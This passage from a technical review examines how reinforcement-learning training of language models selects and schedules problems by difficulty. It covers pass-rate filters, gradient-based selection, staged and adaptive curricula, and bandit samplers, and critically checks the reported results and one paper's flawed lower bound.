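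On eight maths benchmarks, CurES raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 41.6% to 44.9%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 47.6% to 52.4%. With another training algorithm, REINFORCE++, it improved the smaller model's score but slightly lowered the larger one's, from 50.2% to 49.6%. Zeng and colleagues gave all methods the same number of training steps, but CurES also generates four rollouts per problem at the start of each stage to estimate pass rates. CurES changes both the choice of problems and the number of rollouts, so these results don't show how much the preference for intermediate pass rates contributed.

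### A lower bound that fails at one half

A lower bound would be stronger support than an upper bound, because it would guarantee that problems of medium difficulty offer some minimum amount of learning. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) states such a bound, but it is not correct as written.

Their argument uses the penalty that many versions of GRPO impose when the policy drifts from its starting point. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For any β, there is an ideal policy that makes the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Compared with the initial policy, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Bae and colleagues take the KL divergence between the initial and ideal policies as a measure of how much there is to learn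 from a problem. Their Proposition 3.1 is that for every pass rate and every positive β,

divergence ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side peaks at a pass rate of one half. But the paper also gives an exact formula, which makes the claim easy to test:

divergence = log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

| β | Pass rate | Exact divergence | Stated lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.0012495 | 0.0012500 |
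| 1 | 50% | 0.1201 | 0.1250 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 4.31 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.70 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.89 | 4.5 |

At a pass rate of 50%, the exact value is below the supposed minimum for every β. The gap is tiny when β is large and enormous when β is small. The inequality fails for every pass rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. Below 50%, it holds only if β is large enough.

The full proof in the paper's Appendix C shows where the problem arises. It assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1, an assumption missing from the proposition, and expands the formula in powers of 1/β. The last step discards everything of order 1/β³ and above. In the proof's own inequality the discarded terms are negative:

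−p²/(2β³) − p²/(8β⁴)

Removing negative terms from a lower bound raises it, and the higher bound does not follow from the original one. If those terms are kept, the bound is −0.031 at β = 1 and a pass rate of 50%, which is true but uninformative because a divergence is never negative. The paper's more general result, for rewards with several possible values, does keep an error term of order 1/β³. For rewards that follow a normal distribution, the divergence is exactly proportional to the variance.

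The proposition is therefore a good approximation when the penalty is strong, but not a bound. The difference matters because a weaker penalty moves the peak. The exact divergence is largest at

p = β − 1/(e^(1/β) − 1)

which is close to 50% for large β, 42% for β = 1 and 10% for β = 0.1. As the penalty disappears, the peak moves towards a pass rate of zero. Yang and colleagues, for instance, trained without any such penalty.

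With a weak penalty, the ideal policy solves almost every problem that the initial policy ever solves, so the hard problems leave the most room for change. But the divergence measures the distance to the end of training, not how quickly a real run, with a handful of rollouts per problem, can cover it, so the model can still learn slowly from hard problems. The error therefore does not settle whether 50% is the best pass rate for a single step, and it does not affect the paper's experiments, which tested filters directly.

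### Is a large update a useful one?

These measures all treat each problem on its own, but developers train on a problem to improve the model on others. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by guessing. Its pass rate is 50%, which gives the problem the highest possible reward spread, yet training on it may teach the model only to say yes to that question.

Yang and colleagues built a more extreme case. They replaced the rewards on half the problems in the DAPO maths pool with coin flips, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the whole pool. The corrupted problems appear to have a pass rate of 50%. Since their reward doesn't depend on the answer, rewarded and unrewarded rollouts are the same on average, so c equals w and the expected update is zero. But any particular group still has large advantages, which push the model in a random direction. Graves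 and colleagues described the same problem with the squared gradient, using the example of a fair coin.

After 100 steps, a model trained on the problems with pass rates closest to 50% averaged 15.2% on two sets of competition problems, compared with 37.2% for a model trained on randomly selected problems. Of the problems picked for being closest to 50%, 82% were corrupted at the start of training and 87% at step 100.

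Errors in real problem pools rarely produce pass rates near 50%, as a coin flip would. A problem with a wrong reference answer will more often have a pass rate near zero, so a filter that selects for pass rates near 50% would remove it. The experiment shows that a method based only on pass rates can fail badly, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

The alternative in *GradAlign* is to choose problems by the direction of their updates. It needs a small set of trusted validation problems that resemble the task the developer cares about. If v is the gradient of accuracy on those problems and g is a candidate problem's update, a small step of size η changes validation accuracy by about

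η · (g · v)

The product g · v is positive when g and v point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. In each round, the method uses the current policy to generate rollouts for the validation problems and all the candidates, then computes their gradients. It ranks the candidates by cosine similarity, which is g · v divided by the lengths of both vectors, and trains on the highest-ranked ones. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the update, and it worked better than g · v in the coin-flip experiment.

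In that experiment, the method scored 44.4%. Only 18% of the problems it chose at the start were corrupted, rising to 30% by step 100. LearnAlign, an earlier method that compares the gradients of different training problems and uses no validation set, scored 39.1%. By the end, 47.5% of the problems it chose were corrupted, only slightly better than random selection.

Another test used a mixed pool in which only 12% of the problems belonged to the target task, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. A small maths model reached 34.0% on Countdown with *GradAlign*, compared with 10.4% for random selection and 15.2% for preferring problems with a pass rate near 50%. A pass rate doesn't measure whether a problem belongs to the target task. The model could rarely solve Countdown problems at first, so the rule that preferred 50% chose few of them. They made up 8% of its choices at the start and under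 2% by step 50.

The differences were much smaller on WebInstruct, a large collection of questions from the web, with no artificial noise. Across five tests, selection by direction averaged 47.1%, random selection 45.0%, and picking the problems with pass rates closest to 50% averaged 44.3%. In two of the three settings behind these averages, Yang and colleagues had first removed problems with pass rates outside 20% to 80%. On the four tests in those settings, picking the problems closest to 50% averaged 41.7%, against 42.0% for random selection. This fits the mathematics above, in which getting closer to 50% gains little within a broad middle band.

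Selecting problems by gradient direction adds about 65% to the compute of an unfiltered run, by the paper's estimate. It still requires mixed rewards, because a group whose rewards are all the same has no gradient and therefore no direction. It also depends on the quality of the validation set. Ten validation problems were enough for Countdown, where every problem has the same form, but a set that represents the wrong task would steer training towards that task. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) uses the same test to train a generator of programming tasks, rewarding it when the update from a new task points in the same direction as the gradient on trusted tasks.

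LIMR (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) selects problems by their training history instead of by gradients. As Koyluoglu describes it, LIMR keeps the maths problems whose success rate over the course of training follows the model's overall learning curve. A problem that stays at 50% throughout training has a large reward spread but would match a rising curve poorly, while one that the model still fails but is beginning to learn has a small spread now and could match the curve well. Selecting by reward spread and selecting by learning curve agree when the model improves fastest on problems of medium difficulty. LIMR can only be applied after some training, because it needs a record of how the model did on each problem over time. The match is also only indirect evidence that a problem helps the model learn, because success on a problem can improve along with the rest of the pool without that problem having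 caused the improvement.

### Later training and other difficulty levels

The formula 2√(p(1 − p)) gives the same weight to a problem with a 25% pass rate as to one with 75%, at every point in training. Yu and colleagues tested whether this symmetry is a good idea by varying the weights but not the problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on a standard set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. To favour hard problems, they multiplied every advantage by 0.5/√p, which changes a group's total advantage from 2G√(p(1 − p)) to G√(1 − p). This raises the total from 5.3 to 7.5 for a group with one correct rollout out of eight, and lowers it from 5.3 to 2.8 for a group with seven correct. The version that favours easy problems does the reverse.

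Favouring hard problems gave the best results on AIME 2025, the hardest test, while favouring easy problems was slightly ahead on the two easier tests when the model had one attempt per problem. Early in training, the number of correct rollouts rose fastest when the weights favoured easy problems, but favouring hard problems worked better later on. Yu and colleagues suggest that easy problems teach the model the answer format and basic patterns of reasoning, after which only harder problems can improve it further.

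A fixed target of 50% already adapts to the model to some extent, because the problems it solves half the time get harder as it improves. These results suggest that the best target may also fall during training, from above 50% early on to below 50% later. However, the experiment changed the weights within each batch, not which problems the model saw, so it is only indirect evidence about selection.

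Training at one level of difficulty also affects performance at the others. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, measure this by comparing gradients. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on level i, then a small training step on level j reduces the loss on level i by an amount proportional to gᵢ · gⱼ. Dividing by the reduction from training on level i directly gives what they call relative transfer:

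relative transfer from j to i = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

A value of 1 means that training on level j helps level i as much as training on level i itself. Zero means it has no effect, and a negative value means it does harm.

One experiment compared three schedules on three tasks, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One schedule ordered problems from easy to hard, one drew them at random, and the third followed the easy-to-hard order but filled half of each stage with random problems.

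| Task | Easy to hard | Half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM (maths) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| KodCode (programming) | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Each schedule performed best on one task. On Sudoku, the gradients showed strong transfer from the hardest puzzles to the easier ones, so training could end on hard puzzles without hurting performance on easier ones. Transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks, so the easier levels benefited little when a schedule ended with only hard problems. Ding and Ye then adjusted the mix of levels based on the measured transfer, giving more practice to levels that gained little from the current training. This beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, by 2.6, 3.8 and 1.2 percentage points.

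Three tasks are too few to establish that transfer explains the pattern. These experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written solutions, so training on hard Sudoku puzzles could improve performance on easy ones from the first step, even before the model could solve the hard ones. In GRPO, training on a difficulty level where every rollout fails teaches the policy nothing that could transfer until it begins to solve some of those problems.

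## How do filters and schedules based on fixed difficulty scores work?

Filters and schedules based on difficulty scores assigned before training don't change the algorithm that updates the model, so they are easy to add to an existing training run. How well they work depends heavily on the scores, which vary a lot in accuracy and in the effort needed to produce them.

### Where the scores come from

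Some problems come with difficulty labels. In MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems, the labels run from 1 to 5 and follow the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition maths. Puzzles often have a natural measure of difficulty. In Countdown, for example, the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, and puzzles with more numbers are harder.

Labels like these can be reused without extra work, but they predict a model's success only loosely. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the MATH levels with the pass rates of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The average pass rate fell from 86.0% on level 1 to 52.7% on level 5, but problems within a level varied so much that the correlation between level and pass rate was only −0.34. The paper also used OpenAI's general-purpose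 model GPT-4o to rate the DeepScaleR problems on the same five-point scale, with one query per problem. These ratings were almost as closely related to pass rates, with a correlation of −0.32. *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026) used ratings from GPT-4o to filter programming problems, after choosing the cut-off on a benchmark with known pass rates. The filter removed 30% of the pool, including more than 65% of the easy problems.

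The pass rate of a reference model, meaning a model other than the one in training, is a more direct measure. Shi and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math-7B try each problem 128 times and computed

difficulty = 100 × (1 − correct attempts / all attempts)

Some published pools already include such scores. The Skywork-OR1 pool, for example, comes with scores for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) used them to select the 6,702 maths problems that this model failed most often, without new rollouts for scoring.

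Difficulty scores from one model can be badly wrong for another. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on about 8,000 problems that the maths model had solved at least 85% of the time. Early in training, the general model solved only 40% to 60% of them. A filter that removed easy problems based on the maths model's scores would have discarded many that suited the general model.

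Developers can avoid this mismatch by scoring problems with the model they are about to train, but they then have to repeat the scoring for every new model. To save compute, they usually sample only a few attempts per problem, which makes the scores noisy. Separating very hard problems from impossible ones takes far more attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) records how many attempts a model needs for its first correct answer, up to a limit of 256, and averages three such counts, which can take 768 rollouts per problem.

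Length takes less compute to measure. *FastCuRL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divided the DeepScaleR pool by the length of the problem text, because longer problems tended to draw longer answers from a small reasoning model. But a long answer doesn't always mean a hard problem. Some of the longest answers came from problems that list many conditions, which the model checked repeatedly. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) combines length with pass rate. If GPT answers a question correctly in all ten attempts, the number of reasoning steps determines whether the question goes in the first or second training stage.

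### Filtering out easy and hard problems

An, Xie and colleagues turned to filtering in *POLARIS* after training on the DeepScaleR problems greatly improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model but barely improved a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average reward soon passed 0.7, which suggested the problems were too easy for it.

The 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of the 40,000 problems eight times and was then trained on three versions of the pool. One version contained every problem, one contained the 26,000 that the model had failed at least once, and one contained the 19,000 that it had solved at most four times. The 26,000-problem version worked best. The stricter filter also removed about 7,000 problems that the model had solved five, six or seven times, most of which could still have produced mixed rewards.

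POLARIS added problems from another collection, bringing the total to 53,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. For a different model, Qwen3-4B, the developers filtered this set again and kept 30,000. This second pass used about 424,000 rollouts, eight for each of the 53,000 problems. An and colleagues report that the training run had 700 steps of 128 problems with eight rollouts each, or about 717,000 rollouts, and took ten days on 32 H800 processors.

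Filtering between stages takes almost no extra compute because it uses rollouts that the training run has already generated. At the end of each stage, POLARIS deletes the problems with a recorded accuracy above 0.9. Seven correct answers out of eight give only 0.875, so a single group puts a problem over the threshold only if all eight answers are correct. Some problems are therefore deleted by chance. A problem with a true pass rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight correct answers, although its next group would probably have mixed rewards.

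The final 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% on AIME 2025. But POLARIS also changes the randomness of sampling and the maximum answer length, so this score does not measure the filter's contribution alone.

Other filters remove hard problems as well as easy ones. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) chose problems for GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter model by having a 7-billion-parameter model try those in Big-Math, a large public collection. They kept problems with pass rates between 25% and 62.5%. Scoring took four hours on their cluster, compared with 42 hours for training. Training raised the larger model's score from 72.3% to 74.0% on AIME 2024 and from 58.9% to 60.2% on AIME 2025. Without a matching run on unfiltered problems, we can't tell how much of these gains came from the filter.

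More than half of the problems with a pass rate of zero that they checked by hand had wrong reference answers, or answers in a form that the automatic checker could not handle, which is another reason to remove such problems. A filter can therefore help by removing bad data, as in Wu's experiments with mislabelled images, even if difficulty itself matters little. *P1-VL* (2026), a recipe for physics-olympiad problems with diagrams, treats problems with a pass rate of zero separately because some are malformed and others are just hard. It makes 72 attempts at each problem, removes problems with pass rates above 70%, and lowers this limit as training continues.

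*QUBRIC* (2026) tested how much the exact cut-offs matter for open-ended questions, where a judge scores answers against a rubric. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on questions from three ranges of pass rates:

| Training questions | Number of questions | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
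| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

Training on each of the three ranges improved the model, and no range was best on every test. The hardest range did worst overall, but it had fewer than half as many questions, which may explain its result.

### Training in stages

The simplest schedule divides training into stages and gives each stage its own set of problems. Light-R1 does this in supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model first learned from written solutions to 76,000 problems, then from solutions to about 3,000 of the hardest, and finally from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Training on the 3,000 hard problems raised its AIME 2025 score from 57.4% to 64.3% but lowered its score on GPQA, a test of science questions, from 64.3% to 60.6%. The solutions came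 from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the model being trained did not have to solve the problems itself, as it would have to in reinforcement learning.

*FastCuRL* trains with GRPO in stages and changes the length limit on answers at the same time. *DeepScaleR* had raised this limit in steps from about 8,000 tokens to 24,000. At the beginning, 42% of the answers were cut off at the limit. An answer cut off before its conclusion earns no reward, so a tight limit lowers the pass rate of problems that need long solutions.

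Song and colleagues therefore began with the problems whose text was shorter than average:

| Stage | Problems | Answer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorter text | 8,000 tokens |
| 2 | All | 16,000 tokens |
| 3 | Longer text | 24,000 tokens |
| 4 | All | 16,000 tokens |

This schedule raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five maths benchmarks from 48.9% to 57.5% in 860 steps. DeepScaleR's model, trained from the same starting point on the same pool, reached 56.9% in about 1,750 steps. This comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because Song and colleagues also changed the answer limits and picked this schedule after comparing several on the same benchmarks. In a shorter three-stage version, swapping the last two sets of problems lowered the average only from 55.0% to 54.0%.

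Later developers found problems with raising the limit in stages. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a large open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, compared this approach with a single stage at the full limit of 64,000 tokens. The single stage worked better, and the damage from the shorter limits was hard to reverse. An and colleagues likewise recommend starting with the full length when there is enough compute.

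In *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a model from Moonshot AI, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) combine a schedule with weighting. They score each problem using ten attempts by the model after supervised fine-tuning, and also use the grade and difficulty labels that come with the problems. Training starts with easier problems because a weak model produces few correct answers to hard ones. In their test of this idea, a model trained on the full mixture until iteration 24 and then only on hard problems finished ahead of one trained on the full mixture throughout. The test supports concentrating on hard problems after a warm-up, but it does not show that the warm-up needs to use easier problems.

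Kimi k1.5 also tracks the model's success rate on each problem, s, and samples problems in proportion to 1 − s. If the pool contains three problems with success rates of 90%, 50% and 0%, their sampling probabilities are about 6%, 31% and 63%. This focuses practice on the model's weaknesses, but the most frequently sampled problem is the one it never solves. With right-or-wrong rewards under GRPO, training on that problem would mostly produce zero-variance groups, unless a filter had already removed such problems.

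### Fading easy problems out

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) gradually change the sampling probabilities instead of training in separate stages. Their method, E2H Reasoner, divides the problem pool into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. If a dataset has no difficulty labels, they make 20 attempts at each problem and split the pool into quarters by error rate.

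They first tested whether the easy levels were necessary. In Blocksworld, one of their tasks, the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 4% of the trivial puzzles and none of the others, so only the trivial puzzles gave it any reward at the start. Training on the hard puzzles alone left it at zero, but training on an equal mix of all four levels brought it to 21.1% on the hard puzzles.

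Too much practice on trivial problems can also hurt, because the model may learn shortcuts and short answers that fail on harder ones. But if training drops an easy level abruptly, the model may forget it. Parashar and colleagues therefore let neighbouring levels overlap. With K levels numbered k = 0 to K − 1, the weight of level k at step t out of T is

weight = exp(−(x − k)² / (2σ²)), where x = (t/T)^β · (K − 1)

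The position x moves from the easiest level to the hardest, and each level's weight falls with its distance from x. A larger σ mixes the levels more. A β below 1 makes x leave the easy levels sooner. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Point in training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88% | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |
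| One quarter | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| Halfway | under 1% | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| End | under 1% | under 1% | 12% | 88% |

A simpler version, the cosine schedule, needs no settings. With four levels, it starts with probabilities of 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%, gives every level an equal probability halfway through, and ends with the starting probabilities reversed.

The results on the hard level of three tasks, all with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, depended strongly on the settings:

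| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| Separate stages | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gradual, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |
| Cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |

The paper's main figures use the best of the three gradual settings for each task. The choice of setting matters more than whether one uses a schedule or an equal mixture. On Blocksworld, two of the three settings did worse than the equal mixture. The paper elsewhere gives an even higher figure for that mixture, 26.3%. On MATH, where the model could already solve some problems at every level, all the schedules were within 2.4 points of the equal mixture.

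Random variation between runs adds further uncertainty. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) repeated a Countdown experiment with four random starts. Ordinary GRPO scored from 7.7% to 47.0% and averaged 26.4%, while a fixed E2H schedule averaged 35.0%. The schedule scored higher in three of the four runs, mostly because ordinary GRPO stayed at 7.7% twice.

Parashar and colleagues also offer a proof that a curriculum can need fewer samples than direct training on the hard level. The proof assumes that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's final stage. The curriculum then needs fewer samples overall if its earlier stages together use less than m − 1 times as many as the final stage. In the paper's example, the two earlier stages together use 77% as many samples as the final one, so m must be above 1.77 for the curriculum to need fewer.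 The example sets m to 1.8. Experiments would have to test whether easy stages reduce the samples needed in the final stage by that much.

### Letting the model set the pace

E2H moves to harder problems at the same rate whether or not the model is keeping up. AdaRFT, the method of Shi and colleagues, also keeps its difficulty scores fixed, but it uses the model's recent rewards to decide when to move. It maintains a target difficulty, T, on the same scale from 0 to 100 as the scores. Each batch consists of the problems whose scores are closest to T. After the batch, the target changes to

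new T = T + η · tanh(α · (R − β))

R is the batch's average reward, and β is the desired average, normally 0.5. The constants η = 50 and α = 2 set how much the target changes. The tanh function limits the effect of large deviations, so the target can move by at most 38 points at once, and it always stays within the range of scores in the pool.

Suppose T is 40 and the policy solves 60% of the batch. The target rises by 50 × tanh(2 × 0.1) = 9.9, to 49.9. If the policy were exactly as able as the model that produced the scores, it would solve about half the problems at that difficulty and the target would not change. Once the policy has improved enough to solve 65% of them, the target rises by another 14.6 points, to about 64. If it then solves fewer than half, the target falls.

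This feedback makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the reference model solves every problem more often than the policy does, its scores can still give a usable ranking, and the target will settle at a lower number. Even GPT-4o's rough difficulty ratings worked better than training without a curriculum, though rollout-based scores worked better still.

The main experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward. Shi and colleagues took three sets of 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, one mostly hard, one evenly spread and one mostly easy. They compared AdaRFT with ordinary PPO, with a filter that removed problems solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, and with a target difficulty that rose at a constant rate. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after 100 steps:

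| Model | Pool | PPO | Filter | Fixed schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mostly hard | 37.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Even | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mostly easy | 38.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly hard | 44.2% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Even | 44.7% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly easy | 45.1% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 45.9% |

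AdaRFT came first in all six settings, although each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be noise. On average, the filter (41.4%) and the fixed schedule (41.0%) barely differed from ordinary PPO (41.2%). Filtering may help more under GRPO, because PPO's second network can still produce an advantage when every answer to a problem gets the same reward. AdaRFT also improved results with GRPO on the mostly hard pool.

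In a separate test of β, a target success rate of 50% worked better than 20% or 80%. Aiming for 50% also led to easier problems and shorter answers early in training, which made most steps slightly faster.

The paper claims that AdaRFT can halve training time, but this excludes the computation needed to score the problems. At 128 attempts per problem, scoring a pool of 10,000 takes 1.28 million attempts. One hundred training steps, with 1,024 problems each and one attempt per problem, take only about 102,000. For a single run, scoring would therefore require more than twelve times as many attempts as training. Shi and colleagues suggest reusing the scores across many runs or making fewer attempts per problem. With 64 attempts, a score was within five points of the 128-attempt score more than 90% of the time. This somewhat overstates how reliable 64 attempts are, because they were part of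 the 128 and many problems are so easy or hard that their scores barely vary.

### What reports on large open models say

Developers of larger models also use fixed scores, usually as part of a recipe whose components they don't test separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model with about 30 billion parameters, describes both a filter and a schedule. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers tested the model on the reinforcement learning tasks and removed those it always solved. Within each subject area, they then sampled the remaining tasks around a target pass rate that fell steadily during training. They report that this kept learning stable across subjects compared with random sampling.

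*GLM-4.5* describes a more demanding schedule. Training began with moderately difficult problems and later switched to problems that a model had failed in its first eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising after the switch, while it levelled off in a comparison run that stayed with moderate problems. This is compatible with the POLARIS result that a pool of mostly hard problems slowed learning, because POLARIS used the hard pool from the start. The GLM developers also restricted the later stage to problems with verified answers. Wen and colleagues' manual check of unsolved problems suggests that this precaution was necessary.

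For models that also process images, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) sets initial difficulty scores before training by combining the pass rates of several existing models with ratings from human experts. During training, it uses the results of new rollouts to update these scores and adjust the mix of problems.

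## How can a training run learn which groups of problems to draw from?

AdaRFT adjusts to the model, but it needs every problem ranked on a single difficulty scale. A bandit algorithm needs only groups of problems, such as difficulty levels, subjects or datasets, and a measure of how useful each group was when training last drew from it.

Each group of problems is one of the bandit's options, and its payoff is the learning signal in its latest rollouts. Training generates those rollouts anyway, so measuring the payoff takes almost no extra computation. The bandit has to divide training between the groups with the highest payoffs so far and groups that are largely untested.

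As in the experiments of Graves and colleagues, the value of training on each group changes as the model improves, so an effective bandit algorithm also has to give less weight to old results and keep trying groups that recently looked useless.

### Self-Evolving Curriculum

The bandit of Chen and colleagues, Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), starts from a pool that someone has already divided into categories. It keeps a score Q for each category, starting at zero. To fill a batch, it repeatedly picks a category at random and then a random problem from that category. The probability of picking category c is

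probability of c = exp(Q(c)/τ) / sum of exp(Q/τ) over all categories

As in CurES, a larger value of τ, the temperature, makes the shares more even.

The model then generates its rollouts and GRPO updates it as usual. For each category in the batch, SEC computes the payoff r, the mean absolute advantage of the category's rollouts, which is highest when half the answers to a problem are correct. It then updates the score with the same running average as Matiisen's teacher:

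Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

In most of the SEC experiments α was 0.5, so a payoff loses half its weight with every new update.

Suppose there are three difficulty levels, with α = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. The first batch draws equally from all three because every score is zero.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from first batch | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Q after first update | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
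| Expected share of second batch | 61% | 29% | 11% |
| Payoff from second batch | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Q after second update | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| Expected share of third batch | 49% | 43% | 8% |

By the second batch the model is starting to master the easy problems, and the medium ones have the highest payoff. The easy level still gets the largest share of the third batch because its score includes its earlier payoff. The hard level's payoff has doubled, but its share falls because the medium level's score rose by more.

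The temperature τ strongly affects the mix of problems. With τ = 1, the third batch would be 38% easy, 37% medium and 26% hard. The mean absolute advantage cannot exceed 1, so at this temperature SEC can favour one category over another by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. All the main experiments with the smaller model used τ = 1, so any gains there came from fairly mild changes to the mix.

### How much SEC helped

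Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three kinds of puzzle and on the MATH problems. Besides Countdown, they used Zebra puzzles, in which the model works out from clues who lives in which house, and ARC-1D, in which it infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a new row of numbers. For each puzzle, they trained on three difficulty levels and kept a fourth, harder level for testing. The table gives accuracy on the harder puzzles and on three maths tests:

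| Test | 3B, random | 3B, easy to hard | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, easy to hard | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| MATH500 | 66.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 48.6% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
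| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

SEC beat random order on all six tests with the smaller model but on only three with the larger one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already attempt the harder problems and so needs less guidance. On new puzzles at the three training levels, SEC was never more than 3 percentage points ahead of random order.

The paper reports a 33% relative gain for the smaller model on AIME 2024, which is an increase from 18 to 24 correct answers out of 240 (30 problems, eight attempts each). Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. The settings α and τ also differed between experiments, while random order has no settings to adjust.

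In the maths experiments, SEC also started with equal shares of MATH's five levels, whereas random order kept the dataset's uneven proportions. The two mixes therefore differed before SEC had learned anything, and training on a fixed equal mixture would have shown how much the learning added.

The puzzle rewards also complicate the payoff, because a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1 instead of 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. A group of eight wrong answers, four of them well formatted, therefore has the same mean absolute advantage as a group with four correct answers. Early in training, a high payoff may mean only that the model is learning the format.

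SEC also worked with other training algorithms. On the harder Countdown puzzles, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 15.9% to 22.4% with PPO and from 46.5% to 49.4% with RLOO.

### Exploring neglected sources

SEC treats a score based on two problems the same as one based on two hundred. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, published at about the same time, use the same payoff but add a bonus for groups that training has rarely drawn from:

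score = mean |advantage| over the last 300 rollouts + √(2 ln(n + 1) / (nⱼ + 1))

Here n is the total number of problems drawn so far and nⱼ is the number drawn from group j. The score is an upper confidence bound, a standard bandit rule that treats an uncertain option as about as good as it could plausibly be. DUMP turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature of 0.1. After 12,800 draws, a group drawn 100 times gets a bonus of 0.43 and one drawn 2,000 times gets 0.10. If their payoffs are equal, DUMP is about 29 times as likely to draw from the less-drawn group.

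The groups can be whole datasets as well as difficulty levels. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 groups of logic problems from seven datasets, three of which were further divided by difficulty. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one −1.5 and an unreadable one −2. The paper reports that DUMP raised the average test score from 0.90 to 1.17, but the 15 scores in its table average only 1.02. The gain is therefore 0.12 points, or about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy if all the answers are readable. DUMP did better than uniform sampling on nine groups, equally well on two and worse on four.

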